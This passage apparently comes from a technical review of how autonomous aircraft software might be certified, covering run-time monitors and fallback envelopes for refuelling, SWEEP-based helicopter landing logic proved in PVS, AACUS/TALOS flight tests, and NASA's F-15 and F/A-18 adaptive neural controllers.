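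The plan assumes that a proven run-time monitor already exists and leaves its testing to later research. Costello and Xu rely on the monitor to make exhaustive testing of the network unnecessary. Neither the plan nor their work reports test results for the monitor, which is the most important component.

The NASA programme was small, but it encountered some of the problems that Costello and Xu leave unresolved, mainly hardware malfunctions. Four of its nine research flights ended early, because of an overheating instrument system, a hydraulic leak on the receiver, a hydraulic failure in the tanker's drogue equipment and interference on the data link. That link carried the tanker's position to the receiver, and an attacker who sent false positions over such a link could mislead the navigation and the monitor at the same time.

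The fallback position 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue is a sensible place to wait if the tanker flies steadily, but it may be a poor one if the tanker has an engine fire or has to turn sharply. NASA's system could also withdraw to a trail position about 70 feet back and 10 feet lower, and the pilot could take over from there. An uncrewed receiver would probably need a similar second fallback and a rule for choosing between the two.

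Military certification leaves some room to start before all of this is settled. Costello and Adams point out that a defence authority, unlike a civil regulator, can accept the risk of software that falls short of the required development standard. A cautious next step would be to extend Lyon's idea of running the network in the background while a pilot flies the F/A-18. If the monitor also ran in the background, engineers could record each time it would have taken control and compare that with what the pilot did. They could try different cone sizes on the same recordings, though only flights with the automated system in control would show how the aircraft behaves after a reversion.

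## Choosing a helicopter landing site

The refuelling envelope is a volume of air behind a tanker, but an envelope can also be a list of conditions. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) gives such a list for a helicopter that chooses its own landing spot on unprepared ground. While every condition holds, the software may pick any spot. If one fails, the helicopter abandons the approach and flies a planned route back to a holding point.

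Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, illustrate the idea with an empty football field at sea level in calm air. The goalposts obstruct the ends, leaving the area between the two 15-yard lines. Their helicopter needs a clear circle 75 feet across. If the circle must stay within the sidelines, its centre can lie anywhere in a rectangle of 135 by 85 feet. Nobody can predict which point the software will choose, but every point in the rectangle is acceptable.

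The Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter already in service. If it loses its radio link, it flies to a point its operator selected before the flight and lands there without assessing the ground.

### What a pilot checks before landing

Navy and Marine Corps helicopter pilots follow a procedure called SWEEP when they land at an unprepared site. The letters stand for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power.

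- Size: from about 200 feet up, the pilot judges whether the site has enough room and which objects matter. The rotor's downwash will blow a tumbleweed away, but a tall bush under the fuselage can tip the helicopter over.
- Slope: if one skid or wheel touches down well before the other, it becomes a pivot and the helicopter can roll over it.
- Wind: a helicopter lands with little forward speed, so its crosswind limit may be only 5 to 10 knots. Wind also tends to shift close to the ground.
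- Elevation: engines produce less power at higher altitudes.
- Escape route: the pilot picks a way out in case a vehicle or an animal enters the site.
- Power: the pilot works out how much power is left over for hovering, which takes more power high above the ground than just above it.

The pilot repeats the checks all the way to touchdown. Only a fully qualified helicopter aircraft commander may decide to land. Candidates need at least 500 flight hours, and their training includes 17 events on this kind of landing. They then face an oral board, where senior officers describe awkward situations and ask what the candidate would do. The squadron's commanding officer must also trust the candidate's judgement when things go wrong.

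A flight clearance relies on that trust, because NAVAIR certifies that an aircraft is safe in the hands of a qualified pilot. Without the pilot, somebody has to write down what the pilot's judgement contributed. Costello interviewed officers who qualify aircraft commanders, observed three oral boards and used SWEEP as the outline.

### From checklist to state machine

A state machine describes a system as a set of states and rules for moving between them. Costello's version has five working states and ends in either landing or returning to base.

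| State | What the software does | If the check passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Start | Compares fuel with "bingo" fuel, the amount needed to get back to a safe landing area | Go to B | Return to base |
| B. Check site | Selects a site and runs the SWEEP checks | Go to C | Back to A |
| C. Plan approach | Looks for a safe route to a hover above the site | Go to D | Back to A |
| D. Approach | Flies to the hover point and keeps checking SWEEP | Go to E | Fly the escape route, back to A |
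| E. Descend | Descends from the hover and keeps checking SWEEP | Landed | Fly the escape route, back to A |

The fallback therefore has two stages. The helicopter returns to its starting point and tries another site, and it goes home when fuel runs low.

The machine compares fuel with the bingo figure only in state A. State C confirms that there is enough fuel for the approach, but no rule in D or E sends the helicopter home. Suppose an approach and an escape together take six minutes and burn 20 pounds of fuel a minute. A helicopter that leaves state A one pound above its bingo figure comes back 119 pounds below it. Operators who know about this problem can prevent it by adding the fuel for one failed attempt to the bingo figure.

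Costello next converted the state machine into an operational procedure table, which sets nine yes/no variables against the tasks of the landing. Each variable is unknown until the software finishes the relevant task. The table allowed two checks:

- It is *consistent* if no situation calls for two different actions.
- It is *complete* if every situation calls for some action.

The tasks run in order and the first failure ends the attempt, so the nine yes/no variables give only ten possible outcomes rather than 512, few enough for a person to inspect. An attempt ends either with a failure at one of the nine checks or with a landing.

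*Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance* (Costello and Xu, 2023) applies the same method to an uncrewed ship crossing an ocean. The international collision regulations serve as the envelope, so the ship may manoeuvre freely until an encounter triggers one of the rules.

### What the theorem prover checked

The specification then breaks a successful landing into ten propositions in three groups, where ∧ means "and":

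- site suitable = size ∧ slope ∧ no obstructions
- conditions suitable = elevation ∧ wind ∧ power ∧ approach route ∧ escape route
- approach stays suitable = SWEEP holds down to the hover ∧ SWEEP holds from the hover to touchdown

A landing is valid only if the statements in all three groups are true. Costello entered these statements into the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a theorem prover that NASA also uses. A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically and the proof covers every case.

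One lemma is that if the elevation or the wind is out of limits, the site is invalid because of bad conditions. The proof is short because a chain of "ands" is false if any part is false. A certifying official can use the lemma as a statement of what the helicopter will not do, whichever site the software ranks highest.

Costello and Xu also ran the model on 11 hypothetical landing zones. All ten propositions were true for the first zone, and a different one was false for each of the other ten. The model accepted only the first. These zones cover few of the 1,024 possible combinations, but they are well chosen because the ten rejections confirm that each proposition can block a landing by itself, so none has dropped out of the chain by mistake.

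The last step was a protocol, a flow chart that programmers can turn into code. The software checks eight of the propositions before the approach begins. The other two concern the approach itself, so the software can check them only during it. Costello's dissertation lists all 256 possible combinations of the first eight yes/no answers, and only the one in which every answer is yes (11111111) permits a landing.

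Costello and Xu admit that the table may seem trivial, but they argue that technical experts can use it as evidence when deciding whether to accept a risk. The table shows an official every case in which the software must refuse to land, but it doesn't show whether the eight answers are correct.

### One landing zone, worked through

Costello and Xu assume the limits below for a restricted clearance of the H-60, the Navy's standard medium helicopter. The site, which is invented, slopes down towards the north, and the helicopter plans to land facing north.

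| Assessment | Limit | Example site | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size | Clear circle 75 ft across | 90 ft | 1 |
| 2. Slope | 5° nose to tail, 2° side to side | 4° nose to tail, 0° side to side | 1 |
| 3. Obstructions | None that would hinder a safe landing | Short grass | 1 |
| 4. Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind under 5 | 12 knots from 20° right of the nose: headwind 11.3, crosswind 4.1 | 1 |
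| 5. Power | 10% to spare until landing | 14% | 1 |
| 6. Elevation | Below 3,000 ft | 1,800 ft | 1 |
| 7. Approach route | Valid route to the hover point | Found | 1 |
| 8. Escape route | Valid route back to the start | Found | 1 |

The result is 11111111, so the helicopter starts its approach. On the way down, the wind shifts to 40° right of the nose. The crosswind is now 7.7 knots, which changes the result to 11101111, so the helicopter flies the escape route.

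A pilot might have turned towards the wind instead. Turning at least 16° to the right brings the crosswind back under 5 knots, but it also leaves the helicopter partly side-on to the slope. The sideways slope reaches its 2° limit after a turn of about 30°, so any turn between 16° and about 30° would have worked.

If the wind had swung to 60°, the helicopter would have needed to turn at least 36°, and no heading would have met both limits. A badly written program could still approve the site by checking the slope for a helicopter facing north and the wind for one facing 60°, then recording a 1 for each. The logic would be valid, but the landing would still break a limit. The theorem prover can't detect the conflict because the specification treats slope and wind as separate yes/no facts.

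A refuelling aircraft usually reaches the edge of its envelope by moving, but a helicopter can exceed a wind limit without doing anything unusual. A gust can raise the crosswind from 4 knots to 8 between two checks, so the monitor can't react before the limit is broken. The limit therefore has to be well below the crosswind the helicopter can handle.

The power check raises a harder problem because escaping requires a climb, which takes more power than descending. If the check fails because an engine is losing power, the state machine commands a climb when the helicopter is least able to make one. A pilot who loses an engine ten feet above the ground will usually land, but state E has no rule for landing despite a failed power check.

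### What the proof leaves open

Costello and Xu say that their analysis doesn't formally verify the software. Formal verification would require validating every assumption behind the specification and replacing the yes/no variables with more exact definitions.

The specification's assumptions cover much of what a pilot would otherwise judge. For example, it assumes that the software can correctly classify each obstruction as a threat or no threat. This requires telling a tumbleweed from a rock, which is the difficult part of the size check. Engineers have proved properties of some small neural networks, but a sensor scan of a field supplies far more inputs than those networks take.

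The table is complete only in the sense that it covers every combination of its own variables, so it can't reveal a variable that nobody thought to include.

The design has no independent monitor either. The same software chooses the site and runs the SWEEP checks, using the same sensors. If the sensors miss a rock, the software will choose the site and then approve it.

Four naval commanders with the authority to qualify aircraft commanders reviewed the protocol and agreed that it would be sufficient for this landing task, provided the assumptions were valid. Flight tests of a real system give some idea of how well such assumptions hold.

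### Flight tests of AACUS/TALOS

The Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS) was an Office of Naval Research programme to resupply Marines by helicopter. Aurora Flight Sciences built its decision software, TALOS, and installed it in a UH-1 helicopter with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The Federal Aviation Administration allowed the flights on condition that a qualified pilot was always aboard.

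In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu assessed 21 of these flights as though the Navy were testing the system for a clearance. Jewell was a test pilot at Aurora, which makes the paper's unfavourable verdict somewhat more credible. They treated six flights at Quantico, Virginia, as developmental tests, which check whether a system meets its contract. The other 15, at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert, they treated as operational tests, which check whether it can do the job in realistic conditions.

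| | Developmental | Operational |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11 December 2017 to 24 January 2018 | 29 April to 23 May 2018 |
| Standard | Contract requirements | The safety pilot's opinion |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 |
| Size of site | Passed on 6 of 6 flights | Pilot agreed on 14 of 15 |
| Slope | 6 of 6 | 15 of 15 |
| Obstructions | 6 of 6 | 13 of 15 |
| Choice of landing spot | Not scored | 13 of 14 |
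| Abandoning an approach | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Landings the pilot aborted for safety or a breach of requirements | 0 | 0 |

(The operational total is the one that Costello and colleagues state, although their flight-by-flight table adds up to 47.)

TALOS is similar to the protocol but not identical, so its test flights are only indirect evidence about the protocol. TALOS covered size, slope, obstructions, wind and escape route, but the tests didn't evaluate elevation or power. It also stopped updating its wind estimate 50 feet above the ground. At a descent rate of 5 feet per second, it would descend for ten seconds without a new estimate, at a height where pilots using SWEEP are warned to expect wind shifts.

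A team member tested the escape by driving a golf cart into the landing zone during the helicopter's approach. TALOS detected the cart, broke off the approach and flew to the holding point. This is the programme's clearest demonstration of reversion, because the edge of the envelope moved towards the helicopter and the fallback worked.

The escape route came from a planner that samples possible paths at random, but TALOS fixed the route before each approach and displayed it to the safety pilot, so it was known before the helicopter might need it. On 12 December 2017, the helicopter strayed outside its planned escape route because the plan didn't match how the aircraft could manoeuvre. It still got back safely, and Costello and colleagues classed the mismatch as a deficiency to track for possible correction. For a clearance envelope, the mismatch looks more serious, because the safety argument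 depends on the fallback doing what engineers expect.

On the first flight, TALOS chose one landing site too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Both sites met every requirement because no requirement covered roads or bystanders. The pilot took over and landed elsewhere. TALOS also stopped searching as soon as it found an acceptable site, so it could not choose a better one.

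Costello and colleagues set a pass mark of 25 autonomous landings with no safety problems, and judged that the system would have passed developmental testing.

### Where the system could not complete the task

The Marines at Twentynine Palms had not cleared the brush from their landing zones. On the first flight there, TALOS accepted only two of the four sites it evaluated. The safety pilot thought the UH-1 could have landed at a site that TALOS rejected, with careful crew coordination.

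The main cause was the safety margin in the contract. TALOS needed a clear circle with a radius of 10 metres and another 10 metres between that circle and any obstacle. The resulting circle is 40 metres across and has about three times the area of the 75-foot circle in the H-60 specification. If bushes are scattered at random, averaging one per 1,000 square metres, a 75-foot circle has about a 66% chance of containing none, compared with about 28% for the TALOS circle.

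TALOS also classified anything 11 inches high as an obstacle, including shrubs and tumbleweeds that the downwash would have blown away. On one flight, Marines needed water at a site with a lot of foliage. TALOS had difficulty finding an acceptable spot, and the pilot had to land by hand. On another, Marines marked the landing point on a dirt runway with sandbags, which is standard practice. TALOS classified the sandbags as obstacles and chose a different spot, so the pilot took control and landed where the Marines wanted to refuel the aircraft.

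The test results don't fully show this problem. The operational table records whether the pilot agreed with the sites TALOS selected, so wrongly rejected sites may not count against the system. The first desert flight has a "yes" in every column that records the pilot's opinion, even though TALOS rejected half the sites.

Dust caused less trouble than the developers had feared. They had worried that the lidar would mistake it for an obstacle. A helicopter landing in the desert can raise enough dust to hide the ground from the crew, a condition called brownout, and TALOS completed a landing in what the pilot considered full brownout.

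Costello and colleagues concluded that the system was "not effective or suitable" for the task and that NAVAIR would not clear it. Senior officers who qualify aircraft commanders agreed unanimously that it fell short of their standard. But none of its decisions would have created an unsafe condition, according to the paper.

The verdict combines two separate questions, whether TALOS stays within its clearance envelope and whether that envelope is large enough for the mission. The case for a clearance envelope depends on the first, and TALOS mostly did well on it because it did not land when its conditions weren't met. It failed on the second. A narrower clearance, limited to sites that people have already cleared of brush, would fit the evidence better. Even that would need a rule about bystanders, a more accurate escape route and many more than 33 landings.

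### A limit on sensor error

Every variable in the specification depends on the assumption that the sensors give the software an adequate picture of its surroundings. In the final study, Costello looks for a way to measure whether that picture is adequate. Aircraft designers faced a similar problem in the 1920s and 1930s, when they doubted that objective standards could ensure that an aircraft handled the way pilots wanted. The Cooper-Harper scale later solved this by giving test pilots a standard way to express their opinion of an aircraft's handling as a number.

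Instead of the helicopter, Costello's study simulates an aircraft that combines radar with an infrared search-and-track sensor, which detects objects by their heat. Each sensor measures horizontal angle, vertical angle and range, so there are six possible sources of error. Costello simulated 729 combinations of these errors, the number that three settings for each would give. For each combination, he recorded the error in the combined position estimate, in metres, at 20 and 10 nautical miles.

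For each distance, he then used multiple regression to find an equation that predicts the position error from the six sensor errors. To check the equations, he ran 25 more simulations with random sensor errors and compared each result with the prediction, in metres and as a percentage.

An equation like this can define the edge of an envelope. If D is the largest position error at which a decision is still sound, the software may make that decision only while

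predicted position error ≤ D − margin

The margin allows for errors in the equation, and the check runs help to set it. If an authority set the margin at the largest error in the 25 check runs, another run chosen in the same way would have a 1-in-26 chance of a larger error. That is too high for a flight clearance, so the authority would want many more check runs.

The allowable sensor error also depends on distance. An error of 1° in horizontal angle shifts an object sideways by about 650 metres at 20 nautical miles and about 320 metres at 10. If a decision can tolerate a shift of 400 metres, and this is the only error, the sensor must be accurate to about 0.6° at 20 nautical miles but only 1.2° at 10. An aircraft with a degraded sensor could wait until it was closer before deciding.

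Limiting the combined error is also less wasteful than limiting each sensor's error separately. If the infrared sensor measures an angle to within 0.1° and the radar only to within 1°, weighting them by accuracy still gives a combined measurement accurate to about 0.1°. But the monitor needs an accurate estimate of each sensor's current error. If a sensor degraded without warning, the predicted error would not change.

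Someone also has to choose D to suit the task. For TALOS, obstacles had to be at least 20 metres from the centre of the landing spot, and the UH-1's rotor radius is about 7.4 metres. If the helicopter landed exactly on its mark, the lidar could therefore misplace a rock by up to 12.6 metres before the rotor could touch it. With a 75-foot-wide circle, that allowance falls to about 4 metres. The smaller circle would have let TALOS land at more of the desert sites, but it would have required position estimates about three times as accurate.

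## Controllers that adapt in flight: NASA's F-15 and F/A-18 experiments

An adaptive controller adjusts itself during flight, whereas the refuelling network would fly with its parameters frozen and the helicopter's rules stay the same from take-off to landing. NASA flew several adaptive controllers, first on a modified F-15 and then on an F/A-18, with the aim of keeping an aircraft controllable after a failure that nobody had planned for.

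Bosworth (2009), in *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project Full Scale Flight Validation*, dates the F-15's three generations of controller to 1999, 2006 and 2008, and its last flight to 30 January 2009. The 1999 controller was indirect, meaning it estimated how the aircraft was behaving and set the controls from that estimate. The later two were direct, meaning they adjusted themselves to reduce the gap between the response the pilot asked for and the aircraft's actual response, without working out what had gone wrong.

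### What the F-15 learned

The NF-15B was a heavily modified pre-production F-15 with canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a controller built in layers:

1. A reference model turns the pilot's stick movement into the motion that a well-behaved aircraft should produce.
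2. A calculation called dynamic inversion uses a simplified aerodynamic model to find the control-surface positions for that motion.
3. An ordinary feedback loop corrects the difference between the desired and the actual motion.
4. A neural network learns from the errors that remain and adds its own correction.

The network is tiny by current standards. For each axis it multiplies a list of inputs by weights and adds up the results, with 7 weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw. The learning rule for each weight is

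change in W = −G · (U · B + L · |U| · W) · dt

where W is the weight, B is the input it multiplies, U is the remaining error, G sets the speed of learning, L is a damping factor and dt is a time step of 0.0125 seconds. The first term moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. The second pulls it back towards zero so that it doesn't grow without limit.

The designers also capped each weight and set a dead zone, an error threshold below which the network does not learn. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failure and set the threshold 20% above the errors they recorded, so ordinary flying would not change the weights.

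### Where pilots could engage it

The network ran on a single research computer with no backup. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) considered the worst likely failure to be a "hardover", a sudden, sustained command that drives a control surface hard in one direction. The fallback was the aircraft's conventional control laws, which ran on four redundant channels.

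The pilot selected one of two sets of limits before engaging the network. If any quantity went outside its limits, the aircraft reverted to the conventional control laws.

| Quantity | Narrow limits | Wide limits |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | same |
| Mach number | 0.55 to 0.95 | same |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | same |
| Sideslip | ±5° | same |
| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |
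| Roll rate | ±75°/s | ±300°/s |
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Sideways acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |

This is effectively a clearance envelope, but simulation showed that it wasn't enough. When engineers injected a pitch-up hardover, the monitor triggered at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. (The 5 g in the table may be measured from the 1 g of level flight.) In a roll hardover, the monitor never triggered because the sideways acceleration stayed within its limit. The pilots had asked for disturbances of no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight.

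### The floating limiter

The team responded by monitoring the network's commands as well as the aircraft's motion. Their "floating limiter" places a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. The window follows the command slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction eventually reaches the edge. The limiter then slows the command to the window's speed, stops the network's learning and starts a timer. If the command stays at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft reverts. It reverts immediately if the command reaches a fixed outer limit.

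The pitch settings are tight. The network commands angular accelerations. The window is 52°/s², and its edge can drift at up to 90°/s³ when no failure is present. If 52°/s² is the distance from the centre to the edge, a hardover could reach 52 + 90 × 0.10 = 61°/s² in the 0.10 s before reversion, about a fifth of the outer limit of 300°/s².

In the same simulated pitch hardover, the limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g. With a simulated canard failure, a hardover without the limiter produced 11 g and more than twice the design limit load, the largest load the structure is meant to meet in service. With the limiter, the peak was 2.5 g and the load stayed well below 80% of the design limit load.

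However, the limiter required information about the failure, even though the network did not. Engineers set the drift speeds separately for each type and size of failure, and after a three-second transition the pitch setting could be anything from 1 to 90°/s³. They could do this because the crew chose each simulated failure from a cockpit menu. An aircraft in service would have to detect the failure first or use one compromise setting for all failures.

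### Finding conditions that would not break the aircraft

Larson and colleagues chose the flight conditions by running the hardover through a model of the aircraft's structural loads. They simulated a demanding manoeuvre, such as a 4 g turn or a full roll, repeatedly, injecting the hardover half a second later each time until they had covered the whole manoeuvre. A 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If any run exceeded 80% of the design limit load, the team didn't fly that condition unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs brought the load under the threshold.

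*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, gives the threshold for the 2006 flights as 70%. Most measured loads stayed below it, but a few on the ailerons reached 84%. The reserve was necessary, since the worst excursion used nearly half of it. The team had wanted to run the loads model on board as a live monitor, but the model needed more memory than the flight control computer had. They later judged that it wouldn't have been accurate enough.

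Engineers checked the software in parallel by running the same test case on the original design, the program generated from it, and the flight computer connected to a simulator, then comparing the outputs. NASA then ran a witnessed pass-or-fail test of each written requirement, and Boeing ran the 2006 software on real flight computers in St. Louis. The cockpit menus allowed about 450 configurations, and the team tested a small subset of them. Engaging the network with a failure took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room approved and confirmed each selection.

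### Flights with a jammed tail surface

An F-15 controls pitch, and much of its roll, with two horizontal tail surfaces called stabilators. On some 2006 flights the team froze the left stabilator at its trimmed position or 2° or 4° away from it. A pitch command then produces only half the intended pitch and also rolls the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes measured more roll than pitch when the stick was moved fore and aft.

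Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Ratings below 4 are "Level 1", or satisfactory, and a 7 is "Level 3". Both pilots gave the healthy aircraft a 2 for precise tracking.

| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
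| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The project aimed to improve handling by a whole level, and these ratings don't show that, partly because the pilots adapted too. Pilot A disliked the failure the first time, but an unrelated fault ended that flight before the network could be tried. On the next attempt, Pilot A rated the same failure as satisfactory without any help. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who haven't practised on the milder failures.

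Pilot B's two sevens are more worrying. Both came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make it swing more. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft and traced the problem to one weight, which feeds roll into the pitch command and had grown large enough to distort the roll response. A second weight could have cancelled the effect if it had moved from −0.15 to its cap of −0.5. It didn't move because, even while the aircraft was oscillating, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which stops the network from learning too much in normal flight.

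The canard failures were easier for the network to correct. The NF-15B's canards respond to angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable in pitch, and reversing that response made it less stable. With the response at −0.5 times normal, turning on the network improved Pilot A's oscillation rating in formation from 4 to 1, the best score. Pilot B found pitch slightly better but roll worse in a 3 g turn.

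The floating limiter caused no false reversions in normal flying, though it did disengage the system a few times when pilots flew aggressively.

### A network that kept changing

Later flights used more severe canard failures. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how much the pitch feedback could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. The percentages below convert his figures from decibels.

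| Canard response, times normal | Reserve, network off | Reserve, network on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | not yet flown |

This is the best evidence from the F-15 that adaptation is useful, and it doesn't depend on a pilot's opinion. However, the figures are for the network after one fixed series of manoeuvres, and its weights had not settled. When the pilot repeated the last manoeuvre at −1.5, the weights changed again and one reached its cap. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the stronger feedback left less reserve against fast oscillations and could eventually have excited structural vibrations.

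The learning rule would not have stopped this, because the network reduces tracking error and has no measurement of the stability reserve. Bosworth suggests adding that measurement.

### The F/A-18 and three simpler controllers

After the F-15 retired, NASA moved to an F/A-18 called the Full-scale Advanced Systems Testbed. Its research processor sits on top of the standard flight control system, an arrangement that *Initial Flight Test of the Production Support Flight Control Computers* (Carter and Stephenson) calls "piggybacked". *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) lists the automated refuelling tests and later work on adaptive control for launch vehicles among the projects that used this setup.

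Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, wanted something simple enough to verify. They started from a non-adaptive controller based on dynamic inversion, which Miller, in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law*, had tested in a simulator with real flight hardware and then in flight. The pilot could switch on one of three adaptive additions. The simplest has essentially one adjustable number per axis. In roll, the rule is

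rate of change of θ = k · (p_m − p) · p

where p is the roll rate, p_m is the roll rate of the reference model and k is a constant. The controller adds θ · p to the commanded roll acceleration. Suppose the aircraft is rolling right faster than the model. Then p is positive and the error is negative, so θ falls, and a negative θ opposes the roll. The second controller adds a term that restrains θ and slows learning during large motions. The third also has an adjustable offset in each axis.

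The team avoided the F-15's structural problem by flying all the tests at 240 knots and 25,000 feet, where no combination of control-surface positions could exceed the structural limits. The air pressure that loads the surfaces there is about half what it was at the F-15's main test point. A hardover could still have thrown the aircraft out of control, but it had enough height to recover. This safety argument is more convincing than the F-15's because it doesn't depend on a limiter reacting in a tenth of a second. However, the results cover only one speed and height, and restrictions on the research system ruled out landings.

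The simulated failures included an 80% loss of pitch damping, the natural resistance to pitching, and a 117% loss of roll damping, which makes the aircraft tend to speed up a roll instead of resisting it. All three controllers improved the first part of each task, in which the pilot moves quickly to a new position, but made less difference to precise tracking. After a failure, the most elaborate controller was rated as well as the others or better, but it was worse on a healthy aircraft, where one pilot gave it a 5 after the others had scored in Level 1. The simplest controller helped a little and had no significant side effects.

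The second controller produced a severe roll oscillation during formation flight with the roll failure. Air spilling from the lead aircraft's wingtip was pushing the test aircraft steadily to one side, so the roll error was positive most of the time. The learning rule raises θ whenever the error is positive and the aircraft is rolling right, even if damping is not the problem. At first θ exactly cancelled the failure. About 142.5 seconds into the recording, although the aircraft had not changed, θ began to rise towards zero, which brought the failure back. From about 144.5 seconds it rose to the same size with the opposite sign, which doubled the failure.

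Tracking error was also an unreliable measure of handling. With the pitch failure, the second controller brought one pilot's error back to the level of a healthy aircraft, but that pilot rated the handling 5, worse than the 2 for the healthy aircraft with the non-adaptive controller.

### What the fallback inherits

A fallback controller has to start from whatever state the adaptive controller has left the aircraft in. In the simulated F-15 hardover, the conventional laws took over at 6 g while the aircraft was still pitching up, so the load peaked well above the 6 g trigger.

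The control surfaces matter as well. Bomben and colleagues list their positions before and after the 4° stabilator failure:

| Surface | Healthy | Left stabilator frozen 4° from trim |
|---|---|---|
| Left stabilator | 3.3° | −0.7° |
| Right stabilator | 3.4° | 6.4° |
| Left aileron | 0.1° | 5.9° |
| Right aileron | 0.5° | −5.2° |

Reversion apparently cancelled the simulated failure too, since the paper describes reversion as a transition to the baseline aircraft. Each of these surfaces would then have to move by 3° to 6°, possibly in the middle of a roll. The team ruled out larger failures because an unexpected reversion would have disturbed the aircraft too much. They also flew the formation tests at a wider spacing than usual in case the system reverted unexpectedly. Before the rated flights, pilots deliberately disengaged the system during 3 g turns, rolls and rolling reversals, and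 the resulting transients were all mild.

The network can also take over a function that the fallback used to perform. Bosworth explains that one pitch weight gradually takes over from the feedback loop's integrator, which holds the steady correction that keeps the aircraft in trim. Removing the network's command would remove that correction, and the integrator would have to build it up again. A fallback for such a system therefore needs to start from the current surface positions rather than its own stored ones.

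These flights do not show whether reversion would be safe after real damage, when it would not free a jammed stabilator. Simplex assumes that the safety controller can control the aircraft from any state in which it takes over, but an adaptive controller is most useful when conventional control works poorly. The nearest evidence is from the F-15's research controller, which had a 7% reserve at the strongest canard failure with its network off. Reverting to a controller like that might be worse than leaving a misbehaving network engaged.

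### When damage shrinks the envelope

Damage also changes which states are recoverable. A jammed stabilator halves the effect of a pitch command. In the earlier braking example, halving the braking increased the switching distance from 2.4 m to 4.4 m. If the monitor still switched at 2.4 m, the vehicle would cross the limit at about 1.4 m/s and stop 2 m beyond it. An aircraft is more complicated, but its stored recoverable set similarly becomes too large when the fallback loses some control authority.

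NASA made this kind of adjustment by hand. It limited the air pressure on the F-15 to 733 pounds per square foot for most of the simulated failures and to 550 for the largest, which lowered the maximum speed at a given height by about 13%. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes also found that the larger stabilator failures left the remaining surfaces closer to the ends of their travel. A full-stick roll was more likely to run out of control movement after these failures. Gentle formation flying felt the same after all three failures, so a pilot flying gently would not have noticed that the envelope had shrunk.

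A change of configuration can have the same effect without any damage. Bosworth cites a B-1A bomber lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel. The resulting change in stability was more than the control system could handle.

The F-15 team could shrink the envelope because they knew which failure was coming. A direct adaptive controller can't supply that information because it doesn't identify what has changed. NASA's later Learn-to-Fly project returned to the indirect approach. In *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, Snyder, Bacon and colleagues adjust the controller using an aerodynamic model that the aircraft builds of itself during flight. A monitor could in principle use the same model to recalculate its recoverable set, but an error in the model could then cause errors in both the monitor and the controller, much as an error from a shared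 camera could in the refuelling proposal.

### Clearing a system that keeps learning

The F-15's weights could change 80 times a second, so an authority couldn't clear each change as new software. It would have to clear the learning rule, the dead zones, the caps and the limiter as the fixed configuration, and treat the weights as part of the aircraft's changing state, like its fuel load.

The authority would then need evidence that every permitted set of weights is safe, or that the monitor catches the unsafe ones in time. Even with 23 weights, testing only the highest and lowest value of each would mean about 8.4 million combinations. Pilot B's oscillation suggests that testing only these extremes wouldn't be enough, because it occurred with a key weight well inside its range and would have been cured by moving that weight to its cap. The floating limiter might not help either, because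 it guards against large, sustained commands, and a bad weight acquired slowly may not produce one.

Freezing the system between flights is more practical, and the F-15 work shows how an authority might review what a system has learned before it flies again. The aircraft recorded the network's signals each time the network was engaged. Engineers could load the recorded weights into a model, hold them constant and calculate how the aircraft would handle, as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes did after Pilot B's flights. If they had done that before the next flight, they could have rejected those weights.

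An update would not require repeating every test. The hardover simulations use the worst command regardless of what the network has learned, so much of their evidence still applies after the weights change, though the stability and handling results do not. The F-15 team did something somewhat similar. They kept gains, dead zones and caps in separate configuration files, so they corrected some faults by replacing a file without rebuilding the program, then repeated a selected subset of the tests.

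## A collision-avoidance neural network backed by look-up tables

The collision-avoidance network is frozen, unlike NASA's F-15 network, whose learned weights engineers couldn't know in advance. A table also gives the correct output for millions of possible inputs, so engineers can compare the frozen network with the table before flight, one region of inputs at a time. The clearance envelope is the set of inputs for which the network provably agrees with the table. For all other inputs, the aircraft uses the table.

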